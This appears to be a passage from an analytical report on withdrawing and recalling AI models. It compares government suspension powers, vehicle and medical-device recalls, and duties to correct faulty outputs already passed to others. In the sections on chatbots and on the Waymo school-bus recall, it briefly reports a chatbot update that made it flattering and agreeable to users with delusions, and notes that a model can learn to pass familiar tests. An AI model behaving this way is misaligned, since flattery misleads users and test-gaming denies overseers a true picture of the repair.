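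The case of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to a recall for wrong outputs. Its facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and staff followed some of them around the shops or told them to leave. In December 2023, Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for security for five years and to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms developed from them. It had already stopped using the system in 2020, so the order came too late to protect those customers.

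The FTC is slow because it must normally prove an unfair or deceptive practice at a hearing, unless the company settles. It can ask a court for a faster injunction. The slower process suits deletion because deletion is permanent, whereas Anthropic could restore Fable 5 in a day.

Deleting a model can also make the rest of a recall harder, because investigators can no longer rerun old cases on it. An order could avoid this by requiring the company to stop using the model, give a sealed copy to a court or regulator, and delete the copy once the investigation is over.

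### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would give the Commerce Secretary a specific power to suspend or restrict frontier models against an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as help with weapons or an autonomous cyberattack.

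The Secretary could begin by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. Before that order, the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem. A Secretary who thought there was no time for this would have to explain why in writing.

Suppose he serves such an order on 1 September and the developer asks for a hearing on 3 September. He must hold the hearing and decide by 3 October. The order lapses a week after his decision or on 16 October, whichever is earlier, unless he replaces it with a final order. A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days. He can renew it as often as he likes, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

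At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer all the information he had relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supported the order. He would also have to cancel an order once the developer met its conditions or the risk was no longer imminent. He could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

These safeguards have gaps. The Secretary, or an officer he chose, would decide whether the Secretary's own order was justified. Until he issued a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. After that, the developer could sue only in the federal district court in Washington, and the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. Only the developer could ask for the expedited hearing, so a customer like Legion LegalTech would have to wait. Section 8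 also provides no compensation for a mistaken order.

An order could address some of the problems that remain after a rollback by covering modified copies of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded open weights could keep using them.

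The bill would probably have made the June order harder to justify, though not impossible. The government would have had to show a risk of deaths or damage on the scale the bill describes. Anthropic could have argued that the help Fable 5 gave was already publicly available. However, one of the bill's exclusions covers information available from a source "other than a foundation model", so GPT-5.5's ability to find the same vulnerabilities would not have helped Anthropic.

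Section 8 would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If they tried to use another law, a developer could ask a court to block them. But the government could try to avoid this clause by giving a different reason for the restriction. The June letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a court would have to decide whether that was really the same concern as an imminent catastrophic risk.

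### How the powers compare

| Power | Who may order | Evidence | Speed | Hearing | How an order ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 79 | National authority | An evaluation finding that the system breaks the Act | Company has up to 15 working days to act before a ban | Normally beforehand; afterwards in an emergency | The company fixes the system, or the authority or a court lifts the order |
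| AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Withdrawal must be "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed period | Normally beforehand; afterwards in an emergency | The Commission lifts the measure or a court annuls it |
| US export-control letter | Commerce Department | The department's own judgement of the security risk | Immediate | None required beforehand | The department lifts it; no time limit |
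| FTC deletion order | FTC or a federal court | Proof of an unlawful practice, or a settlement | Usually months or years | Before the order, unless the company settles | Most orders last 20 years; deletion is permanent |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 (bill) | Commerce Secretary | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Immediate once served | Beforehand if there is time; otherwise within 30 days of a request | Lapses after 45 days, or 90 days for a final order, unless renewed or cancelled earlier |

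Article 20 is not in the table because it places a duty on companies and gives no one the power to issue orders. California has no entry because SB 53, its law on frontier models, relies on incident reports and financial penalties and gives no official an express power to withdraw a model. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new duties on developers about transparency, audits and incident reports. It does not list withdrawal orders among those subjects, so California could arguably still create a power to issue them.

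### Acting before a hearing

A hearing before a suspension protects the developer from a mistaken order, but leaves the model running in the meantime. If a jailbreak lets people produce working cyber weapons, a wait of ten working days may be far too long, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and a later order can't retrieve the code.

American courts have long allowed officials to act before a hearing in emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city seize poultry that inspectors thought was rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law under which inspectors could immediately close mining operations that posed an imminent danger. The law gave inspectors specific standards and entitled the mine's owner to a prompt review.

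The June letter lacked both protections. It set no published standard that other developers could follow, and Anthropic's only practical remedy was to negotiate. Export-control decisions are also exempt from most ordinary US law on judicial review of agencies. A challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing it misjudged the evidence.

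A vague power can also influence companies that never receive an order. Later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to organisations vetted by the White House. It had not planned this limit but agreed to it when the government asked, according to Lau and colleagues. OpenAI may have thought the request was sensible, but it had also just seen what happened to a competitor that refused one. A right to a hearing doesn't help much here because there is no order to challenge.

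Most of the main critics think governments should have some power to stop a release. Anthropic's statement accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is fair, clear and based on technical facts. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei called for such a power, with third-party assessments and protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a procedure.

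The FRONTIER Act would meet some of these demands but would not necessarily make a mistaken suspension shorter. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks. Under the bill, a developer that asked for a hearing on the first day could still be waiting for a decision after four weeks. However, the developer would get a record of the government's evidence, the government would have to justify the order, and the order would lapse on a set date.

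A shorter first order would reduce the harm from mistakes. For example, the law could let the Secretary suspend a model for seven days on his own authority, but require a judge's approval to extend the suspension. The judge could hear secret evidence in private. The government could still act within the hour, and the judge would check its reasons before most customers had rebuilt their software around another model.

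Narrower orders would help too. Section 8 would let the Secretary restrict particular users, uses or channels of access, or suspend a model only while it lacks a specified safeguard. In June, such an order might have required Anthropic to block the reported technique and to restrict Fable 5's work on software until it had. Anthropic had no means of applying the nationality ban to only some users, even though the ban looked narrow. Officials need to ask the developer what it can switch off before they choose a restriction.

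Fairness between companies is harder to guarantee. If two models have the same weakness and officials order only one withdrawn, its users will move to the other, and the total risk may fall very little. None of the powers in the table expressly requires officials to test comparable models before they act. A simple rule would require them to test those models within a few days of the order and publish the results, leaving out details that would help attackers.

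### Bills and the later federal framework

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 1 December his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. One reported change is that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

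Democrats won control of both chambers in November, but a Republican president can still veto their bills. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), several ideas have support in both parties, including compulsory kill switches. Requiring kill switches would ensure that developers can shut a model down, but would not settle when a government may order them to. Developers can already shut down hosted models, as Anthropic showed on 12 June.

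The Trump administration has developed a framework under the June executive order. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system. When he wrote in October, the administration had not made the framework public, and it was unclear which models it covered.

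## What recalls of vehicles and medical devices show

Most powers to withdraw an AI model are new or untested. The United States has supervised vehicle recalls since 1966, and some recent recalls concern AI software that drives a car or helps drive it. In these cases, a regulator counted the affected vehicles and could check afterwards whether the repair worked.

### The vehicle recall procedure

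The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle recalls in the United States. A manufacturer must recall vehicles that break a federal safety standard or have a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk. The manufacturer may find the problem itself, or NHTSA may find it by investigating complaints and crashes. NHTSA can order a recall, but manufacturers usually agree to one first.

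A manufacturer that decides a safety defect exists has five working days to tell NHTSA. It must normally write to owners within 60 days and offer a free remedy, usually a repair. It must then report how many vehicles it has repaired, in eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones (NHTSA, 2026).

If crashes or complaints continue after a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to investigate whether the remedy works. One query into power brake and steering failures took more than two years, from February 2024 to May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026).

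### Repairs sent over the air

Owners have to take their cars to a garage for a mechanical repair, and many never do. A manufacturer can send a software update to the car over the internet, but the update is still legally a recall if it fixes a safety defect.

Updates can reach nearly every recalled car. Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 89.7% of them had been updated by Tesla's first report, on 1 May 2024, and 98.8% by the end of 2025, which left about 24,000 without the update.

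A company that owns its whole fleet can do better still. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, knows which software each car uses, so it can identify the affected cars from its own records. It doesn't have to write to owners or wait for them to accept the update.

Because software updates are so quick, the repair often comes before the recall. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the recall covered software released before the version of 7 November 2024, so Waymo had released the replacement six months earlier.

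Recalling software that a company has already replaced still creates a public account of the fault and gives NHTSA a stated remedy to check. A company that sends only an ordinary update does not have to file completion reports. In April 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into a Tesla feature that lets owners move their cars by phone, partly because Tesla had improved it through updates. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the known incidents had caused only minor property damage. NHTSA added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

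### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front, while the driver is supposed to watch the road. NHTSA reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside 489 because there was too little information, another driver was at fault, or the crash was unrelated. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* (2024) divides the other 467 into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
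- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, it left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal, and drivers' misuse of Autopilot appeared to play a part in them. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them attentive. Like the A-level formula, Autopilot could need a recall even if it hadn't malfunctioned.

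Tesla agreed to a recall on 12 December 2023, after more than two years of investigation. The update made warnings larger on some models, checked drivers' attention more strictly in certain situations, and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. It also added an option to turn Autopilot on with one pull of a lever. With this option, accidentally overriding the steering would also switch off the cruise control, and the car would slow down noticeably.

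On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query. It had found 20 crashes in updated cars, across all three groups. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes other problems. In tests with the driver-monitoring camera covered, NHTSA could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The one-pull option was off by default in cars that received the update, and drivers could change the setting while driving. Those cars still counted as repaired in Tesla's completion figures.

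Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy". The 20 crashes of updated cars show that the danger remained, but not whether it had decreased. The crash rate would be one per 25 million miles if those cars had driven 500 million miles on Autopilot, but one per 5 million if they had driven 100 million. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the miles driven on Autopilot with and without the remedy.

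NHTSA also asked why Tesla had left two related updates out of the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes on wet roads, and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in turning lanes.

### Cruise's 2023 recall

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about six metres.

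California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped driverless trips nationwide two days later. On 7 November, 36 days after the crash, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a collision. The fix was never properly tested, because General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, before driverless service had resumed.

The case also showed that a regulator relying on companies' reports can misjudge a fault if those reports omit the most important fact. Cruise's first crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

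### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its folding stop sign is extended. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and afterward a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and should move. As in OpenAI's early explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy, the problem came from a combination of changes.

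The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and NHTSA began investigating on 17 October, after press reports. On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a repair ahead of its normal schedule. It had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, 56 days after the first known case.

On 24 November Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had a software fix and, if so, whether it would file a recall. On 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, Waymo's safety board decided to file one. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

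Waymo's cars still passed school buses after the update. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported a case on 1 December, according to CBT News. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes another on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

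In January the software stopped correctly, but a person gave the wrong answer. The November repair may therefore have fixed the cause Waymo identified without removing the danger to children. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, concludes that the recall did not fully address the problem.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the recorded incidents had happened after the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

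Both statements could be true. The faulty release was on most cars for about two months, whereas the repaired software had been in use for almost a year. If 40 of 100 incidents happened in the first two months and 60 in the next twelve, the monthly number fell from 20 to 5, though most incidents came after the repair. A lower rate would not mean the fault was gone, however, and fleet size and school holidays also affect the comparison.

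### Waymo's recalls in 2026

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and a creek swept it away. Its sensors had detected the water, but the software had only slowed the car. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if fast roads might flood. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still working on a permanent repair when it filed the recall report, published by NHTSA as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

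Waymo could have acted earlier. Another of its cars had to be rescued from high water in the same city on 4 April, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Waymo's chronology for NHTSA starts on 20 April and does not mention that rescue.

Freeway roadworks caused more persistent trouble. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April when Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

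The problem came back in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts eleven incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Chen's (2026) *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California banned Waymo from its freeways. The company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November it filed another recall, which covered 4,488 vehicles according to Rivers' (2026) *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and had no final remedy yet, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

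Waymo filed a second recall the same day for the same number of vehicles. In May one of its cars had stopped at a junction on a police officer's signal, then lost sight of the officer, moved off and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished the repair on 6 November, about six months after the crash.

| Recall | Vehicles | Time taken | Did the fault return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot, December 2023 | 2,031,220 | Over two years from investigation to recall | Yes, 20 crashes in updated cars within five months |
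| Cruise, November 2023 | 950 | 36 days from crash to recall | Driverless service never resumed |
| Waymo, school buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 56 days from first known case to full repair | Yes, possibly from other causes |
| Waymo, floods, May 2026 | 3,791 | Restrictions the same day | No final repair when Waymo filed the recall |
| Waymo, construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | 79 days from first listed case to full repair | Similar incidents from October |
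| Waymo, closed lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Repair unfinished at filing | Freeway trips suspended |
| Waymo, police signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | About six months from crash to full repair | Too early to tell |

A company can evidently install an update on every car without fixing the fault. Waymo could keep its cars out of construction zones by keeping them off freeways, but they went back to entering closed lanes when it lifted the restriction in spring and again in summer. An operator that replaces a restriction with a repair should therefore lift the restriction gradually and watch for the old behaviour.

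Some software repairs seem to work. Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars in early 2025 because excess voltage could damage a circuit board and make the steering heavy, according to Quartz (2026). The EV Report found that owners' complaints fell after the update, and NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026. That fault had one physical cause, whereas a car can enter a closed lane for many reasons, and a repair may fix only some of them.

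### AI-enabled medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised many medical devices that use AI, such as software for finding tumours in scans. Most reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows, usually without a new clinical trial, that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025, JAMA Health Forum) compared 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024 with the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices, about 6%, had been recalled, with 182 recall events in total and an average of about three per recalled device. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

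Recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test of the device on patients or their data. Such testing might well have caught some of the faults, but the study cannot show this, because companies that skip validation may also be less careful in other ways. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, perhaps only because their products had more users who could notice a fault.

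The share of early recalls is also hard to interpret, because a sample with many recent devices will show a high share of early recalls even if new devices are no riskier than old ones. A device authorised in early 2024 had been on the market for less than a year when the study's sample ended, so any recall by then had to be early. If every device had a constant 2% chance of a recall each year, about a tenth of the recalls would come in the first year among devices followed for ten years, compared with about half among devices followed for two years.

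A recall count also excludes errors that nobody has discovered. A device with no recalls may be accurate, or few hospitals may use it, or nobody may be checking its results. Some recalls of AI devices may involve a cable or a battery rather than the AI.

The FDA can approve some changes to a device in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and the tests that each must pass. It can then make those changes without a new application. This could speed up repairs, but an unexpected fault may need a change that the plan does not cover. An update also does not correct results the device has already produced, so a hospital may have to call patients back for re-examination.

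### Liability for software and missing updates in the European Union

A recall prevents further harm but does not necessarily compensate people who have already suffered it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It explicitly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the supplier's computers.

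The previous directive, from 1985, generally let a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Under the new directive, this defence fails if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, and the cause was within the manufacturer's control. Suppose an app that calculates insulin doses becomes inaccurate in 2028 after a change to phone software. If the app's maker could have sent a fix and did not, it cannot escape liability by proving that the app was accurate when sold. If it sent a fix and the customer refused to install it, the maker would normally have a defence.

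The directive makes companies pay for some of the harm if they don't provide updates, though it does not itself require them to do so. Making them pay reduces the problem Posner described, in which a company neglects safety because others bear the cost. The directive also lists recalls among the circumstances a court must consider when deciding whether a product was defective. That could make a company reluctant to announce a recall, although leaving the fault in place would risk further claims.

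Proving a defect in AI software can be very difficult for someone who cannot inspect the software. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

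The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. A woman whose housing benefit stopped because of a faulty score could not use the directive to recover the missing payments, though she might have a claim against the benefits office under other laws. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so some publishers of open weights would not be liable, but a company that built those weights into a product it sold could be.

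Under the directive's introductory text, information is not a product, so an e-book with a wrong medicine dose falls outside the rules. A chatbot is software, but it may cause harm through a similar sentence. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer is a defect in the software or mere information.

### How far the comparison holds for chatbots and other general-purpose models

People can usually describe a vehicle defect and test for it. The law specifies when a car must stop for a school bus, and an engineer can park a bus on a test track and count how often a car drives past it. OpenAI could see that its April 2025 update made its chatbot too flattering, but no similar rule sets the level of flattery at which a developer must recall a model.

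Some wrong answers are easier to define. A chatbot that recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine is wrong by any standard, and a tester can ask about a thousand medicines and count the errors. But users can ask the same question in more ways than a tester can try, and a model that answers correctly in a test may fail when someone mentions the medicine halfway through a long conversation. Waymo's experience suggests that cars and chatbots differ here only in degree, because its cars also met situations that its engineers had not anticipated, even though roads vary much less than conversation.

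What a company must do to repair a fault therefore depends on how it defines the fault. If a developer defines it as one bad training signal, removing the signal completes the repair. If it defines the fault as harmful agreement with users who have delusions, it has to keep testing for that behaviour, whatever the cause. Defining the fault by the behaviour is harder but protects users better. The developer should also test the repair on conversations that were not used to develop it, because a model can learn to pass familiar tests.

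The developer of a hosted model controls it much as Waymo controls its fleet. The developer can update every copy it runs and report what share of requests still reaches the faulty version. Publishers of open weights have less control than Tesla, which had identification numbers for its cars and could tell which had installed an update. These publishers couldn't calculate a reliable completion percentage because they would have no reliable count of all the copies.

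The recall query may be the most useful part of the procedure to copy. A month after a developer repaired a serious fault, an independent tester could check for the same behaviour, then check again after the next major update and publish the results. The developer and the tester would have to agree beforehand on the test and an acceptable failure rate. Otherwise, like NHTSA with the 20 Autopilot crashes, they could show that the problem persisted after the repair but not know how much the repair had helped.

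## Correcting outputs that others have already used

Updating an AI model to fix a defect does not correct the old outputs in other people's files. To correct them, someone must work out which outputs the defect affected, reach the people who received them and get those people to act. If an output was an action, such as a payment, someone must also reverse it or make up for it.

### Tracing outward from a defect

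Operators can trace an output only if they kept a record of it. The record should include the output, the model version, the input, the time and the recipient. An operator can use the version to list everything a faulty release produced, and the input to narrow that list to cases that could have triggered the defect. The time helps when the fault began with a change in the data rather than a new version.

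American medical laboratories keep records of this kind. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard* (2011) requires them to record the identity of each specimen, when it arrived, the date of every test and who performed it. If a technician turns out to have misused a machine, the laboratory can list every patient whose specimen that person tested.

A search usually starts from one wrong output. Suppose a claimant complains that a benefits office's program has hugely overstated her income. She wrote her weekly pay as "£85,50", and version 12 of the program read it as £8,550. Engineers confirm that this version makes the same mistake whenever someone uses a comma as a decimal point. The office can then:

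1. list the 60,000 claims that version 12 processed
2. pick out the 2,400 with an amount written that way
3. run those claims again on the repaired version, which gives a different result for 900 of them
4. check which of the 900 results led to a decision, and which other offices received them.

The second step could miss cases if the defect is broader than the engineers think. The office can test this by re-examining a random sample of the 57,600 claims it excluded, though even if it checked 299 and found no errors, more than 500 of the excluded claims could still be wrong. The third step works poorly for a chatbot because the chatbot's answer may change by chance. Someone would have to compare the old and new answers and decide whether they differ in substance.

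Tracing gets harder when the records belong to different organisations. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company can follow a session from start to finish in Claude Code, its own programming tool, but cannot reliably link separate requests from a customer's software into one session. To do that, it would need the customer's records as well.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that AI systems attach a transaction number to their requests, which would help the services receiving them find the resulting actions and possibly reverse them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that keep information between tasks, recommends linking each action to the records that justified it. If a stored address later proved wrong, the operator could use these links to list every parcel the system had sent there.

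### When the logs are missing

Privacy law can limit how long organisations keep the logs they need to trace faulty outputs. The GDPR forbids them to keep personal data for longer than they need it, and a full log of a chatbot's conversations may include details of people's illnesses and debts. The EU's AI Act, however, requires automatic logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. An organisation that deletes logs after six months will have lost the earliest ones if it discovers a defect in the system's eighth month of use.

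An operator can reduce the conflict by deleting the text early and keeping a short index of case numbers, model versions, times and recipients. A case number that can be traced to a person is still personal data, but it reveals much less than a conversation. However, the operator can then no longer search by input. In the example, the office would know which 60,000 claims version 12 had processed but not which of them contained a misplaced comma, so it might have to contact every claimant or ask for the forms again.

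If the index is gone too, recipients may still have copies. The operator can publish the dates when the faulty version was running and describe what its errors look like, so that people can check their own files. It can also estimate how many letters are wrong without knowing who received them. If 8 of 400 randomly chosen letters are wrong, about 2% of all the letters probably are. That would be about 1,000 wrong letters out of 50,000, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 400 to 2,000. Such an estimate can help an office decide whether to contact everyone.

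### Why most errors can survive a good correction

Suppose a system has produced 1,000 wrong outputs. The records identify 90% of them, notices reach 80% of the recipients of those outputs, and 60% of the people reached act on the notice. The share corrected is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432

or about 43%. Of the 568 errors that remain, the operator never found 100, failed to reach the recipients of 180, and told the recipients of the other 288 without result.

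Although tracing is important, improving it would help less than getting more people to act on correction notices. Perfect records would raise the share of outputs corrected to 48%. Getting 80% of the people reached to act, instead of 60%, would raise it to about 58%. An operator with fairly good logs should therefore probably spend any extra money on clearer notices and reminders.

The losses grow each time someone passes an output on. Suppose every recipient sent the wrong figure to one other office, and only those who act on the notice forward it. If the forwarded notices are as effective as the first ones, 48% of them will reach the second office and lead to a correction there. Because some second offices will never be sent a notice, only about 21% of all second offices will correct the figure.

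### Legal duties to chase an error

A few laws already require organisations to pursue mistakes they have passed on. They differ most in whether anyone has to ask first.

An American who finds a mistake in her credit file can dispute it under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (Title 15 of the U.S. Code). The credit agency normally has 30 days to investigate, with up to 15 more if she sends relevant information during that time. If the agency finds that the entry is wrong or cannot verify it, it must promptly correct or delete the entry and tell whoever supplied it about the change.

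When an agency deletes a mistake from a person's report, it must notify lenders, landlords and employers who have already seen the mistake only if the person asks it to and names them. The requirement covers only those who received the report within the previous two years for employment, or within six months for any other purpose. If the agency deletes a false debt in September, the person can require it to notify an employer who rejected her the previous November, but not a landlord who rejected her in January.

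The Act also bars an agency from restoring a deleted entry unless the supplier certifies that the entry is complete and accurate, and it requires the agency to tell the consumer within five business days of restoring it. Corrections to AI outputs need similar protection. If an office corrects a machine-written figure in one database, the next automatic update from another database could easily overwrite the correction.

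Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects or erases someone's personal data to tell each recipient of the data. The person doesn't have to ask for these notices, although the correction itself often begins with their request. They can also ask who the recipients are. The article sets no deadline for the notices and makes an exception if notifying a recipient is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An organisation with poor records could try to use this exception, since it cannot notify recipients it never recorded.

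The rule for American laboratories is stricter about when the duty begins. Once a laboratory detects an error in a reported result, it must promptly notify the authorised person who ordered the test and, where applicable, the person using the result, and send them a corrected report. Federal regulations (eCFR) define an authorised person as someone whom state law allows to order tests or receive results, so this will often be a doctor rather than the patient.

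When a medical laboratory corrects a report, it must keep copies of both the original and the corrected version so that anyone who later reviews the treatment can see what the doctor knew at the time. An organisation that overwrites a wrong AI output destroys the evidence needed to explain decisions that relied on that output.

NHS England's *National Patient Recall Framework* (2022) gives hospitals and other specialist services guidance on calling patients back when their earlier care may have been faulty. It followed an inquiry into the surgeon Ian Paterson that, according to the framework, found that recall procedures paid too little attention to patients' needs.

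In a patient recall, a senior executive sponsors the work and appoints a named person to run it. The team decides which patients to include, and may change the criteria as it learns more. It tracks each patient in a database, keeps their GP informed and gives the patient a contact. Clinicians then review the patient's care against the standards of the time, and the patient receives a letter in plain language. Patients who decline to take part get contact details in case they change their minds.

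The framework sets no fixed deadline for telling patients. The organisation should tell them as soon as it can after agreeing the reasons for the recall and setting up support. This avoids frightening patients before anyone can answer their questions, but it also gives a slow organisation an excuse to delay. A separate legal duty of candour requires healthcare providers to be open with patients when things go wrong.

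| Duty | Who must hear about the error | How soon | Does it start automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, supplier of the data | Whoever supplied the wrong entry | Promptly | Yes, after the investigation |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, past recipients | Recipients the consumer names, within the time limits | No fixed period | No, the consumer must ask |
| GDPR, Article 19 | Every recipient, with exceptions | No fixed period | Yes, once the organisation corrects or erases the data |
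| US laboratory rules | The person who ordered the test and, where applicable, the user of the result | Promptly | Yes, once the laboratory detects the error |
| NHS recall guidance | Patients within the scope of the recall, and their GPs | As soon as the provider is in a position to tell them | No, the provider has to launch a recall |

The laboratory rule is the best model for AI outputs that go to a known customer, because the error triggers the duty even if nobody complains. The rule depends on the laboratory knowing who ordered each test. None of these duties would normally require a chatbot's developer to contact people after the chatbot told them the wrong dose of a medicine. The GDPR comes closest, but a general statement about a medicine isn't personal data.

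NHS England warns that a recall can be stressful, so a provider should avoid including patients unnecessarily. A benefits office that wrote to all 60,000 claimants about the comma would needlessly worry at least 57,600 people, unless it had lost the records it needed to exclude them.

### Whether recipients use a correction

In scientific publishing, even a public and permanent correction often goes unmentioned by people who cite the work. Journals normally mark retracted papers as retracted, and anyone can look this up. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 5.4% of them acknowledged the retraction. Some of the other passages were probably written before the retraction appeared, so their writers could not have known about it.

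People may also keep relying on information after they have read that it is wrong. In Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said that the cupboard had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, even though they remembered the correction. They did so less when the correction came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson.

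People care more about their own work than about an invented fire, so a professional might be more careful than the readers in the experiment. But the experiment suggests that a notice should both withdraw the wrong answer and give the right one, as a laboratory's corrected report does. A caseworker told only to "disregard the income figure in our letter of 3 May" may fill the gap with the figure she remembers.

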